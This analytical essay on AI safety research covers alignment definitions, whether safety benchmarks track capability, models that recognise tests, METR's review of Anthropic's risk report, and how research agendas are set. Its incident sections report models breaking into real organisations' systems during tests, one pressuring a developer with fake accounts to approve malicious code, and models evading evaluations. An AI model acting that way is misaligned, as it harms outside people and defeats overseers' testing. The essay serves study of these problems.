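In 2018, shortly after attending a workshop on AI safety, Jon Gauthier questioned whether work on current systems would help with much more powerful ones. He compared this work to dealing with horse manure in 1890s New York. The city had more than a hundred thousand horses, and their waste polluted the air and spread typhoid. Banning horses would have stalled the city's growth, so a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the manure. Cars then replaced horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which the planner could not have prepared for.

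Gauthier concluded from this that a problem may vanish, as manure did, or may remain while its solutions stop working. Runaway horses killed pedestrians and so do cars, but nobody could have put an airbag on a horse. He thought most basic features of machine learning would probably be obsolete within decades. His examples included reinforcement learning, training a system before using it, and limiting an agent to actions whose effects its designer had specified. He called such a change paradigmatic, meaning a change of tools and procedures, which is a simpler idea than Kuhn's.

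Paul Christiano had already made the opposing case in 2016. He thought there was a reasonable chance (more than 10%) that people would build AI as capable as humans without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. If so, researchers could start on alignment right away with existing methods. He thought a concrete system available now was one of the best things to work with, even if researchers were sure that at least one big change was coming.

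He also argued that not knowing the details could slow researchers by only a limited amount. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on which of several designs people end up building, and the most likely design has a 25% chance. Researchers who work on that design today will be right one time in four, so knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive (1 / 0.25). The argument is valid, but it assumes that somebody has already thought of the design. If the eventual design is on nobody's list, just as the car was not on any planner's list, this limit does not apply.

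In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he expected his favoured approach to alignment to share subproblems with whatever mattered later, even if it turned out not to be the answer.

### Who was right?

Christiano has been right about the techniques so far. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks that learn by small adjustments, and developers still use reinforcement learning to train them. Gauthier's prediction was about decades, so eight years is too short to refute it. One of the features he named has already disappeared, because an agent that can write and run any program is not limited to actions whose effects a designer specified.

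His claim that problems may vanish fits smaller problems better than the five on this list, all of which remain. For example, hardly anyone now needs to know how to teach an agent to play Atari games from a tenth of the usual rewards, or how to keep an agent from falling off a simulated island.

His claim about solutions was closer to the truth. General impact penalties and reweighted training data both suited systems with a small, well-defined world, and neither transfers easily to an agent working on someone's computer. But learned reward models carried over from Atari games to chatbots, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about shared subproblems.

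Two of Gauthier's colleagues suggested that safety research might itself bring about the change in technology. Learned reward models, which researchers developed to solve a safety problem, partly support this idea because they helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use.

### Stating problems by function or by technique

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) stated each problem both as a goal, such as overseeing work that takes too much time or money to check, and as a technical problem, such as learning from rewards given on only 10% of attempts. The goal doesn't depend on the kind of system, but the technical problem makes sense only for systems built in a particular way.

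The functional and technical versions can be compared fairly directly because the same people wrote both at the same time. The functional versions have lasted much better. All five still describe ways agents go wrong in 2026, while most of the technical versions are solved, superseded or too narrow to matter. Safe exploration changed its meaning the most, and its name also comes closest to describing a technique, since "exploration" is a standard term for part of reinforcement learning.

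Five problems from one paper are a small sample, and they are easy to sort into the right groups once the outcome is known. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because "avoid negative side effects" is too general for any result to settle, so it would have survived almost any change in technology. Someone could have listed "cure disease" as a problem in 1900, and it would still be open. The grid with the island was a much better problem by the standard of Wentworth's fifty researchers, since anyone could tell whether an agent had fallen in the water.

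Experiments tied to a technique can also shed light on the broader question if somebody checks whether the results carry over. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models which learned to cheat on a toy number puzzle also cheated in more realistic settings. Gallego repeated the grid experiments with written scenarios about tasks such as moving a database, and got similar results. But researchers can learn little from a near-perfect score on the island about whether a language-model agent will stay inside its sandbox.

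## Disagreement over what counts as success in AI safety

Hardly any AI safety researchers would say that the field has solved alignment, but their reasons would differ. Some would say that nobody can tell what an AI system is really trying to do. Others would say that nobody has yet built the superintelligent systems the problem is about. Still others would say that accidents with ordinary systems keep happening for reasons that have little to do with the model. A result that one of these researchers considers a breakthrough might seem irrelevant to another.

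### A system that tries to do what its operator wants

Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, one of the narrowest, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who makes an honest effort. If the assistant buys apples, not knowing that the boss prefers oranges, Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. Teaching the assistant more about the boss's tastes would make it more useful, but no more aligned.

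The definition covers only motives, which its supporters consider the urgent part of the problem. A system that means well can ask questions and avoid drastic steps until it understands more, so its mistakes seem less likely to be disastrous. They could still be serious, and Christiano pointed out that an aligned system might accidentally build an unaligned one.

Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows how to establish what an AI system is trying to do, and how developers trained it doesn't settle the question. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want many other things. The phrase "what the operator wants" is also unclear when the operator is confused or undecided.

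Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that a well-meaning system could still damage people's values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or sincerely offer them moral arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Under Christiano's definition these are failures of competence, and Dai worried that people would treat anything not called "alignment" as less important. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and regretted writing a sentence that did something like that. He still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives so people could discuss it on its own.

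### Superintelligence without a takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines success mainly by what happens in the world. His subject is superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human expert at almost every kind of thinking. To solve the problem, in his view, people must build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control to them, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and be able to safely use the agents' most valuable abilities. Losing control means that AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet.

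Carlsmith also names two ways of escaping disaster without solving the problem. People have avoided the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, which he thinks is the current situation. They have handled it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or only under severe restrictions.

Carlsmith's standard is less demanding than it may sound. People need to be able to use superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but they don't have to do it, and a dictatorship that controlled such AI could meet the standard while using it badly. The solution also doesn't have to last. One company could solve the problem in this sense while another company's AI is already out of control, and Carlsmith accepts that such a solution isn't enough on its own when developers are competing hard. He leaves the later problems to the first safe superintelligent systems,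 which he expects to be better at them than we are. That seems reasonable if people can tell that those systems are really helping, but it depends heavily on that judgement.

Nobody can fully test this standard yet, because it is about systems that don't exist. Christiano's definition at least applies to AI systems people use today.

### Failures of whole arrangements

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared real incidents with the problems on the 2016 list and found that its vocabulary described some of what had gone wrong, but not enough. They argued for studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, because that is where safeguards work or fail.

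In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone, and Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Either a better vision system or a second person in the car might have saved Herzberg.

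More recent incidents have the same mixture of causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, so the fourth case, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August.

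If Claude believed it was in a simulation, it was arguably doing what the testers wanted, like the assistant who bought apples. If it saw signs that the systems were real and explained them away, its motives look worse. Anthropic has given both kinds of explanation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress in a letter that the wrongly configured test explained the incidents better than any fault in Claude's goals did, but later retreated from this claim. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

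Raji and Dobbe would probably not want to choose between these explanations, because fixing either problem would have prevented the break-ins. A properly isolated test would have kept a reckless model from doing harm, and a more careful model would have stopped when the targets looked real.

### One system that passes and fails

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to manage outpatient appointments. The managers ask it to shorten the waiting list without turning away anyone who still needs care. The agent does its best, asking the managers about conflicting instructions and telling them about its own mistakes. It offers appointments by text message, and under a rule the managers wrote years earlier, anyone who doesn't reply within two days comes off the list. Six months later the list is 30% shorter, partly because older patients who never read the messages have come off it. Nobody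 at the hospitals is responsible for hearing from these patients.

This agent passes Christiano's test because it was trying to do what the managers wanted, though it misunderstood why people had not replied. It fails Raji and Dobbe's test because the arrangement as a whole harmed patients, and better motives in the agent would not have helped them. By Carlsmith's standard, the agent is neither a success nor a failure, because it can't take over anything and booking appointments doesn't require superintelligence.

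Now suppose that a superintelligent successor also runs the hospitals' medical research. It would rather control their budget for its own purposes, but their safeguards prevent this, so it does excellent work on everything people ask of it. If this is true of such systems generally, people may have solved the problem in Carlsmith's sense, but they have not solved it in Christiano's, because he does not count restraining a system with the wrong motives as aligning it.

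More data would not settle these disagreements. The managers could count the patients who wrongly lost their places, and everyone might accept the count. That number would matter a great deal to Raji and Dobbe but would hardly change Christiano's verdict, which depends on what the agent was trying to do. And as long as the safeguards hold, the managers can't tell from appointment records whether a successor wants to help or has no better option. As with Rittel and Webber's example of poverty, anyone who chooses what to measure has already partly chosen an account of the problem.

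### Do safety tests measure safety?

Researchers can at least check whether a safety test measures anything besides general ability. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in a 2024 study called "Safetywashing", their word for presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They reduced these to one capability score per model, using a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. Then they compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety test. The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is:

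ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If five models have the same order on both tests except that the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for both a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions and a test of moral judgement, so a developer could expect to improve both scores just by building a more capable model. It was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models knew more and were therefore less safe.

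Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to work on problems that general progress would not fix by itself. That is a sensible way to use limited effort, but a test can still be important if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A false answer about a dose can harm a patient just as much whether the model was ignorant or deceitful. Someone who shares Christiano's view has good reason to discount a test that mostly measures knowledge. Raji and Dobbe have less reason to, since people come to harm when organisations deploy systems that don't work.

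Evidence since then suggests that some kinds of harm don't go away as models improve. The coding agents that Chen and colleagues tested finished nearly all their tasks, but usually did the damage the researchers were looking for along the way. In a more alarming case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

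Lack of ability does not explain the model's behavior. METR (2026) had found in June that Mythos 5 could do some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do.

The 2024 comparison would also be harder to repeat with today's strongest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When all the strong models answer nearly every question correctly, a few lucky answers can decide their ranking, and a correlation based on that ranking means little.

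### When models recognise tests

XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training may have changed how the models act, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, we can infer very little from their results about how they behave outside tests.

A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is bad, meaning that it misbehaves in one out of five situations when it thinks nobody is checking, and that a good model never misbehaves. If the model passes 20 tests in a row, how likely is it still to be bad?

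| Can a bad model recognise the tests? | Chance that a bad model passes all 20 | Chance that a model which passed is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| It recognises each test separately, with a 95% chance | 82% | 8.3% |
| There is a 95% chance that it recognises them all, and otherwise it recognises none | 95% | 9.6% |

In the first case, the tests are nearly conclusive. In the second, they barely reduce the initial worry. A thousand tests would still catch almost any bad model, because it would fail to recognise about fifty of them as tests. The third case is the worst, because a thousand tests would be hardly more informative than twenty. This could happen if every test came from the same developer and had the same artificial style.

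A model can also look worse than it is if it is wrong about whether it is being tested. In the four break-ins, Claude's instructions described a simulation, and Claude might have been more careful if they had described a real network. So a result can mislead in either direction if researchers don't know what situation the model thought it was in.

Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and they can look inside a model for signs that it has noticed a test. These methods should help, but neither can show that a model never notices. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes it a research priority to develop evaluations that still work on a model that can detect them. It describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". It also notes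 that developers increasingly use AI systems to run safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the evaluators as well.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October and agreed that the risk was low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this in the way the company supposed.

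The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so Anthropic's argument depends partly on what the models can't do. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is "very unlikely". Anthropic based this second claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

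A model that recognises tests weakens the last of those four kinds of evidence most directly. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its assessment and acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. In March, METR (2026) had raised the same problem as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public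 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and they say their conclusions did not change. Since the review was still critical, the veto is probably less of a concern than their limited access.

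It matters which reason for "low" is correct, because the reasons don't last equally long. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough ability to cause one, and a failure of the safeguards. Two companies could calculate the same risk from very different figures:

| | Chance the model is misaligned | Chance it is capable enough | Chance the safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are certainly capable enough |
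|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 30% | 1% | 50% | 0.15% | 15% |
| Second company | 0.6% | 50% | 50% | 0.15% | 0.3% |

These figures are invented, and real safeguards might also fail more often against more capable models. But both companies could honestly report the same risk today, though only the second has made much progress on alignment. Anthropic is closer to the first company, according to METR's reasoning.

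The limit on capability is also becoming harder to confirm. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from automated R&D were low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

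This would not count as a solution under any of the three accounts. We can't infer what a model is trying to do from its lack of ability. Carlsmith would say that we are still avoiding the problem. Raji and Dobbe would ask about the developer whom Mythos 5 pressured, who hardly figures in an assessment of catastrophes because the developer suffered no catastrophic harm. People inside Anthropic also distinguish this from a solution. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub on LessWrong, 2025) thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

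### Agreeing on parts of the problem

Researchers can work together without agreeing on the final goal. People with different ideas about alignment can still want to know whether a particular safeguard works, and several smaller problems have tests that Wentworth's fifty researchers would probably accept.

Before each test, engineers can check that the model won't have internet access by running a program inside the test environment that tries to connect to the outside by every route they can think of. If the program connects, the test isn't ready. Checks like this would probably have prevented the four break-ins.

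Another goal is getting an agent to stay within written permissions when a forbidden shortcut would be easier. Researchers can test this by giving the agent many such tasks and counting the runs in which it does something forbidden. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 did so in about 21% of runs. Even with no failures in 43 runs, its true failure rate could have been as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, assuming the model doesn't recognise the tests.

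Researchers can also practise finding hidden aims. One team trains a model to pursue an aim and keeps that aim secret from other teams, who try to discover it. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data. Researchers have little room to argue about whether a team succeeded, because the first team knows the right answer.

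How far would solving these satisfy each camp?

| Subproblem | Christiano | Carlsmith | Raji and Dobbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping tests offline | No, since the model's motives are the same | Partly, because it closes one escape route | Partly, because it repairs one safeguard |
| Staying within permissions | Partly, if the model doesn't know it is a test | Partly, though a superintelligent agent might act differently | Partly, if the permissions protect the people affected |
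| Finding a planted aim | More than the others, because it is about what a model is trying to do | Partly, if the methods still work on much abler models | Very little by itself |

Nobody would call the whole problem solved, but none of the camps has a good reason to oppose the work. The reply is therefore a good argument for getting on with research, but a weaker argument that the larger disagreement doesn't matter. Researchers may choose these subproblems partly because they are easy to score, and an agent that solved all three could still lose the hospitals' older patients. An aim that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

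Medicine shows that partial agreement can be enough to test treatments. Doctors still debate what causes irritable bowel syndrome, and no laboratory test identifies it, but in 2012 the US drug regulator set out how to judge a treatment for patients whose main symptom besides pain is constipation. A patient counts as responding if, in at least half the weeks of treatment, their worst daily pain, averaged over the week, falls by at least 30% and they have at least one more complete bowel movement than in a typical week before treatment. In a trial of the drug linaclotide published that year, about 34% of patients met this standard, compared with 21% on a placebo. Two doctors with different theories of the illness could both accept that result. The chronic Lyme disease partnership had no such neutral question because its list assumed the disputed cause.

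People who agree on a trial can also end up disagreeing about its pass mark. The PACE trial, which British researchers published in 2011, compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, another illness whose cause doctors and patients dispute. To enter, patients had to score 65 or less on a 100-point scale of physical function. The researchers had planned to require a score of at least 85 for recovery, among other criteria, but later lowered that threshold to 60. A patient could therefore get slightly worse, going from 65 to 60, and still meet that criterion for recovery.

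## How AI safety agendas are agreed, ranked and updated

Researchers who disagree about what would count as solving alignment can still sign one list of research topics, as long as they don't have to settle that question to do so. The broadest such list in AI safety is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Other authors have set priorities by polling specialists or collecting suggestions from one company's staff, and one group just records what researchers are already doing.

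### Two conferences in Singapore

On 26 April 2025, more than a hundred people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several Chinese research institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) describes how the group produced its list of priorities. A committee of eight senior researchers wrote a draft, sent it to everyone attending, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They based the draft on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science backed by 33 governments, and on at least thirteen earlier sets of priorities.

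Song and colleagues knew that the contributors used the same words differently, so they added a glossary, without claiming that its definitions were better than anyone else's. They observed that in much current research, alignment means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". People with different theories can work together under that definition, but it leaves out motives, the only thing Christiano's definition covers.

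Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote the organisers' own account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They called the Consensus "a living document" and a research roadmap, though it has no dates or ordered targets.

The second conference, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee joined a new steering committee of 14, along with Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies founded. The contributors included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had anyone on the 2025 list. But all the contributors spoke as individuals, so none of these companies has endorsed the document or committed anything to it.

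### What the second edition changed

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, kept the first edition's three main areas, which are assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are running. The main differences are these:

| | 2026 edition compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| New entries | Models that recognise tests; open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify; building safer agents; agents that deal with other agents; companies' internal use of AI |
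| Promoted | Societal resilience, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention misses, is now a fourth main area |
| Shortened | Systems whose safety is guaranteed by design |
| No longer separate entries | The science of measuring AI risk; precise editing of models; "model organisms", which are models given a fault so that researchers can study it; corrigibility, which means getting an agent to accept correction or shutdown; off-switches |
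| Declared solved | Nothing |
| Ranked | Nothing |

Societal resilience had only a paragraph in the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues gave it a chapter because incidents had kept growing despite efforts at prevention. They were particularly worried about open-weight models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and whose safeguards a user can remove. Some of the chapter rearranges earlier material, since the 2025 edition had already covered incident response and the tracking of AI systems in its section on control. The newest part is about institutions for agents, such as reputation systems and ways for agents to make contracts.

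The reasons for the additions are clear, but Bengio and colleagues give none for the omissions. The introduction to model editing's old chapter still mentions it although its entry has gone, so somebody may have cut the entry for length without deciding that the topic was unimportant. Off-switches are partly covered in a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which includes among its ten principles that people must be able to interrupt an agent. In 2025 corrigibility shared an entry with agent foundations, the subject long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's Malo Bourgon contributed to that edition, but the next one lists no contributors from the institute. This may be a coincidence, but a student interested in corrigibility can't tell whether the field lost interest in it or nobody was there to argue for including it.

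Neither edition gives its entries a success criterion, so it would have been hard to declare a problem solved. The goal of a typical entry is better benchmarks or more robust safeguards, with no stated level that would be enough. The second edition does begin most sections with a short note on recent progress and remaining difficulties. According to one, leading models make fewer accidental false statements than they used to, but researchers have caught some being strategically dishonest.

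The problems closest to being solved are those where research is no longer the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues call the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children "comparatively mature", and think the main needs are shared standards that companies adopt and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also think existing methods could probably have prevented some of the past year's incidents. Such problems deserve attention, but researchers can do little when a company doesn't use a known remedy, so it would help to list these problems separately from those that nobody knows how to solve.

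The contributors largely agreed on what belongs on the list but not on how to prioritise it. Bengio and colleagues single out research that the year's events made more urgent, and group the most pressing work under seven policy headings, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mental health. They don't rank the headings or the items under them, so a government that can afford only a few projects still has to choose them itself.

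For revisions, the Consensus relies on named people in charge and a conference that has met every year so far. It has no rule for retiring problems, and it records additions more carefully than removals.

### A survey that did rank

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to produce the ranking that the Singapore contributors avoided. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose broad categories that matched their expertise, and together they made 546 assessments, about ten each.

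They rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the averages:

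promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 had enough ratings to rank. The table shows the top five and three from further down, with the number of people who rated each in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
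| 2 | Testing for abilities useful in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested or trained | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models' internal parameters | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
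| 45 | Designing AI systems whose safety can be verified | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The respondents clearly preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, but the exact order is much less reliable. If one more person had given the top area a 3 for importance, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.13, tying it with cyberattack testing for fourth place. The same extra vote would have lowered the promise score of the sixth-placed area, which 16 people rated, by only about a third of a point. The fifteen shortlisted areas were also supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two fall short on tractability.

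Different people also rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, then asked respondents to rate the areas they knew. Many must therefore have rated their own subject, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the results. If specialists in one area gave more generous ratings than specialists in another, their area could rank higher even if both groups thought their areas equally valuable.

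The second question favoured cheap, quick work. Controlling access to a model's parameters came joint third for importance but 44th overall, because few respondents thought $10 million would achieve much. A government with $100 million to spend could reasonably start with that problem. O'Brien and colleagues also published a separate list of important problems that seem to need more money or time.

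Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to be ranked, including everything under fairness, privacy and ethics. Another unranked area was testing whether AI can automate AI research, which has since become a main concern in METR's reviews of Anthropic. Someone who read only the ranking would not have known this area was on the original list.

The spread of the ratings is more useful than the ranking. Respondents agreed most about detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, where ratings typically differed from the average by about half a point on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about designing systems whose safety can be verified, where ratings typically differed by about 1.7 points. Some thought this work was vital and others thought it was close to useless, so the average made it look mediocre. The Singapore Consensus gave a version of the same idea its own entry in 2025 and shortened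 it in 2026.

Some of the survey respondents' preferences have held up. Respondents gave high ratings to research on interactions between agents more than a year before the Singapore Consensus added an entry on building agents that interact with one another.

### One company's suggestions and a map of the field

In January 2025 Anthropic published a list of AI safety research directions. It had asked the members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into categories and called the result a "tasting menu". The team cared mainly about future catastrophes, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control, and wanted outsiders to do research that AI developers could use.

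A few people who work together can be more specific than a hundred who have to agree. Anthropic, for example, suggests a way to study what happens when a model's trainers make systematic mistakes in judging its answers. Researchers take a task with known answers, add mistakes to the marking scheme, and make sure the model understands the mistakes. They train the model on the faulty marks, using the protective method they want to test, and then mark its work with the correct scheme. Wentworth's fifty researchers could probably agree on whether the method had helped, although planted mistakes, like planted aims, may be easier to deal with than natural ones.

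Other parts of Anthropic's list are as vague as any other list. One set of questions is about whether a model has goals of its own and ever hides them, and Anthropic admits that many such questions are ill-defined. The list also covers only what interested one team at the company. Mental health, for instance, is a policy heading in the 2026 Singapore Consensus but doesn't fit easily into a list about humans losing control of AI.

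Gavin Leech and a small group of collaborators have compiled the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* roughly once a year since 2023. For each line of research, the review lists the aim, how the work is supposed to help, who does it, who funds it, some recent results and the main criticisms. It doesn't tell anyone what to work on. Leech's group started it because researchers lacked common knowledge of who was doing what and which projects people had abandoned.

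A map like this is useful for checking the other lists. If the Singapore contributors call a problem urgent and the map shows three people working on it, a funder has found a gap, but more money may achieve little if three hundred people already work on it. The map can't show whether those people are working on the right thing, and it misses research that companies keep private. It was also compiled quickly, as its name suggests, so its account of any one project is a starting point.

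### Who acts on these lists?

There seems to be no public record of a funding call or research project that began because of either edition of the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues hope to inform research funding, but they describe a year of progress without crediting any of it to the first edition. It is too early to judge the second, which came out in July 2026. Civil servants may also have used either edition without mentioning it.

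The other lists have no better record of attracting funding. Anthropic said it was not offering support for the research directions it recommended. O'Brien and colleagues mention several funding calls in areas their respondents liked, but those opened before the survey's results came out.

In one of those calls, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million on research in 21 listed areas, including experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Researchers who wanted the money had to propose something that fitted the list, whether or not they considered it authoritative. A funder's list can therefore change what people work on more reliably than a consensus can, even if fewer people had a say in it.

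### Plans made by the people who do the work

A company can assign its own staff and computers to a plan. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It said that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it was solved.

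On paper this was a stronger commitment than anyone has made to the Singapore Consensus, but it lasted only ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised fifth. OpenAI could abandon its own promise, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

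Some of the research continued after the team disbanded. In its best-known experiment, the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, GPT-2, to see whether a strong system could outperform its teacher. This was a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic, where Leike was by then working, recommended more such work in its 2025 list, eight months after the team disbanded.

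Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has changed its plans without breaking up. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explained that the team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A full explanation had proved very hard to get, while turning a model's internal activity into readable text was going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

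Nearly two years earlier, the survey respondents had given some of their most scattered ratings to the detailed analysis of models' inner circuits, but they largely agreed that researchers should check whether interpretability methods work. A single team can act on a judgement like that in weeks, because the people who revise the plan also carry it out. Lindsey also gave the reasons in public. But other groups may follow a prominent team too readily. An 18-month horizon suits a company that needs monitors soon, but it rules out work that might take ten years, which someone else will have to fund.

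### One agenda or several?

A single agenda makes most sense where the work is useful only if everyone joins in. Bengio and colleagues want companies to pool reports of AI incidents, much as rival aircraft makers share accident data. They also want common standards for identifying agents online, since a website can't do much with agents' credentials if every company issues a different kind. For tasks like these, rival agendas would mostly cause delay. A single document also helps governments new to the subject, which may have no one able to choose between two laboratories' priorities.

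When choosing research bets, however, a funder that worked down the survey's ranking would run out of money long before it reached work on verifiable systems, which ranked 45th. Some specialists think this work is among the most valuable in the field, and separate agendas would let them pursue it. Models of scientific diversity give some support to this approach, but only if the groups judge independently.

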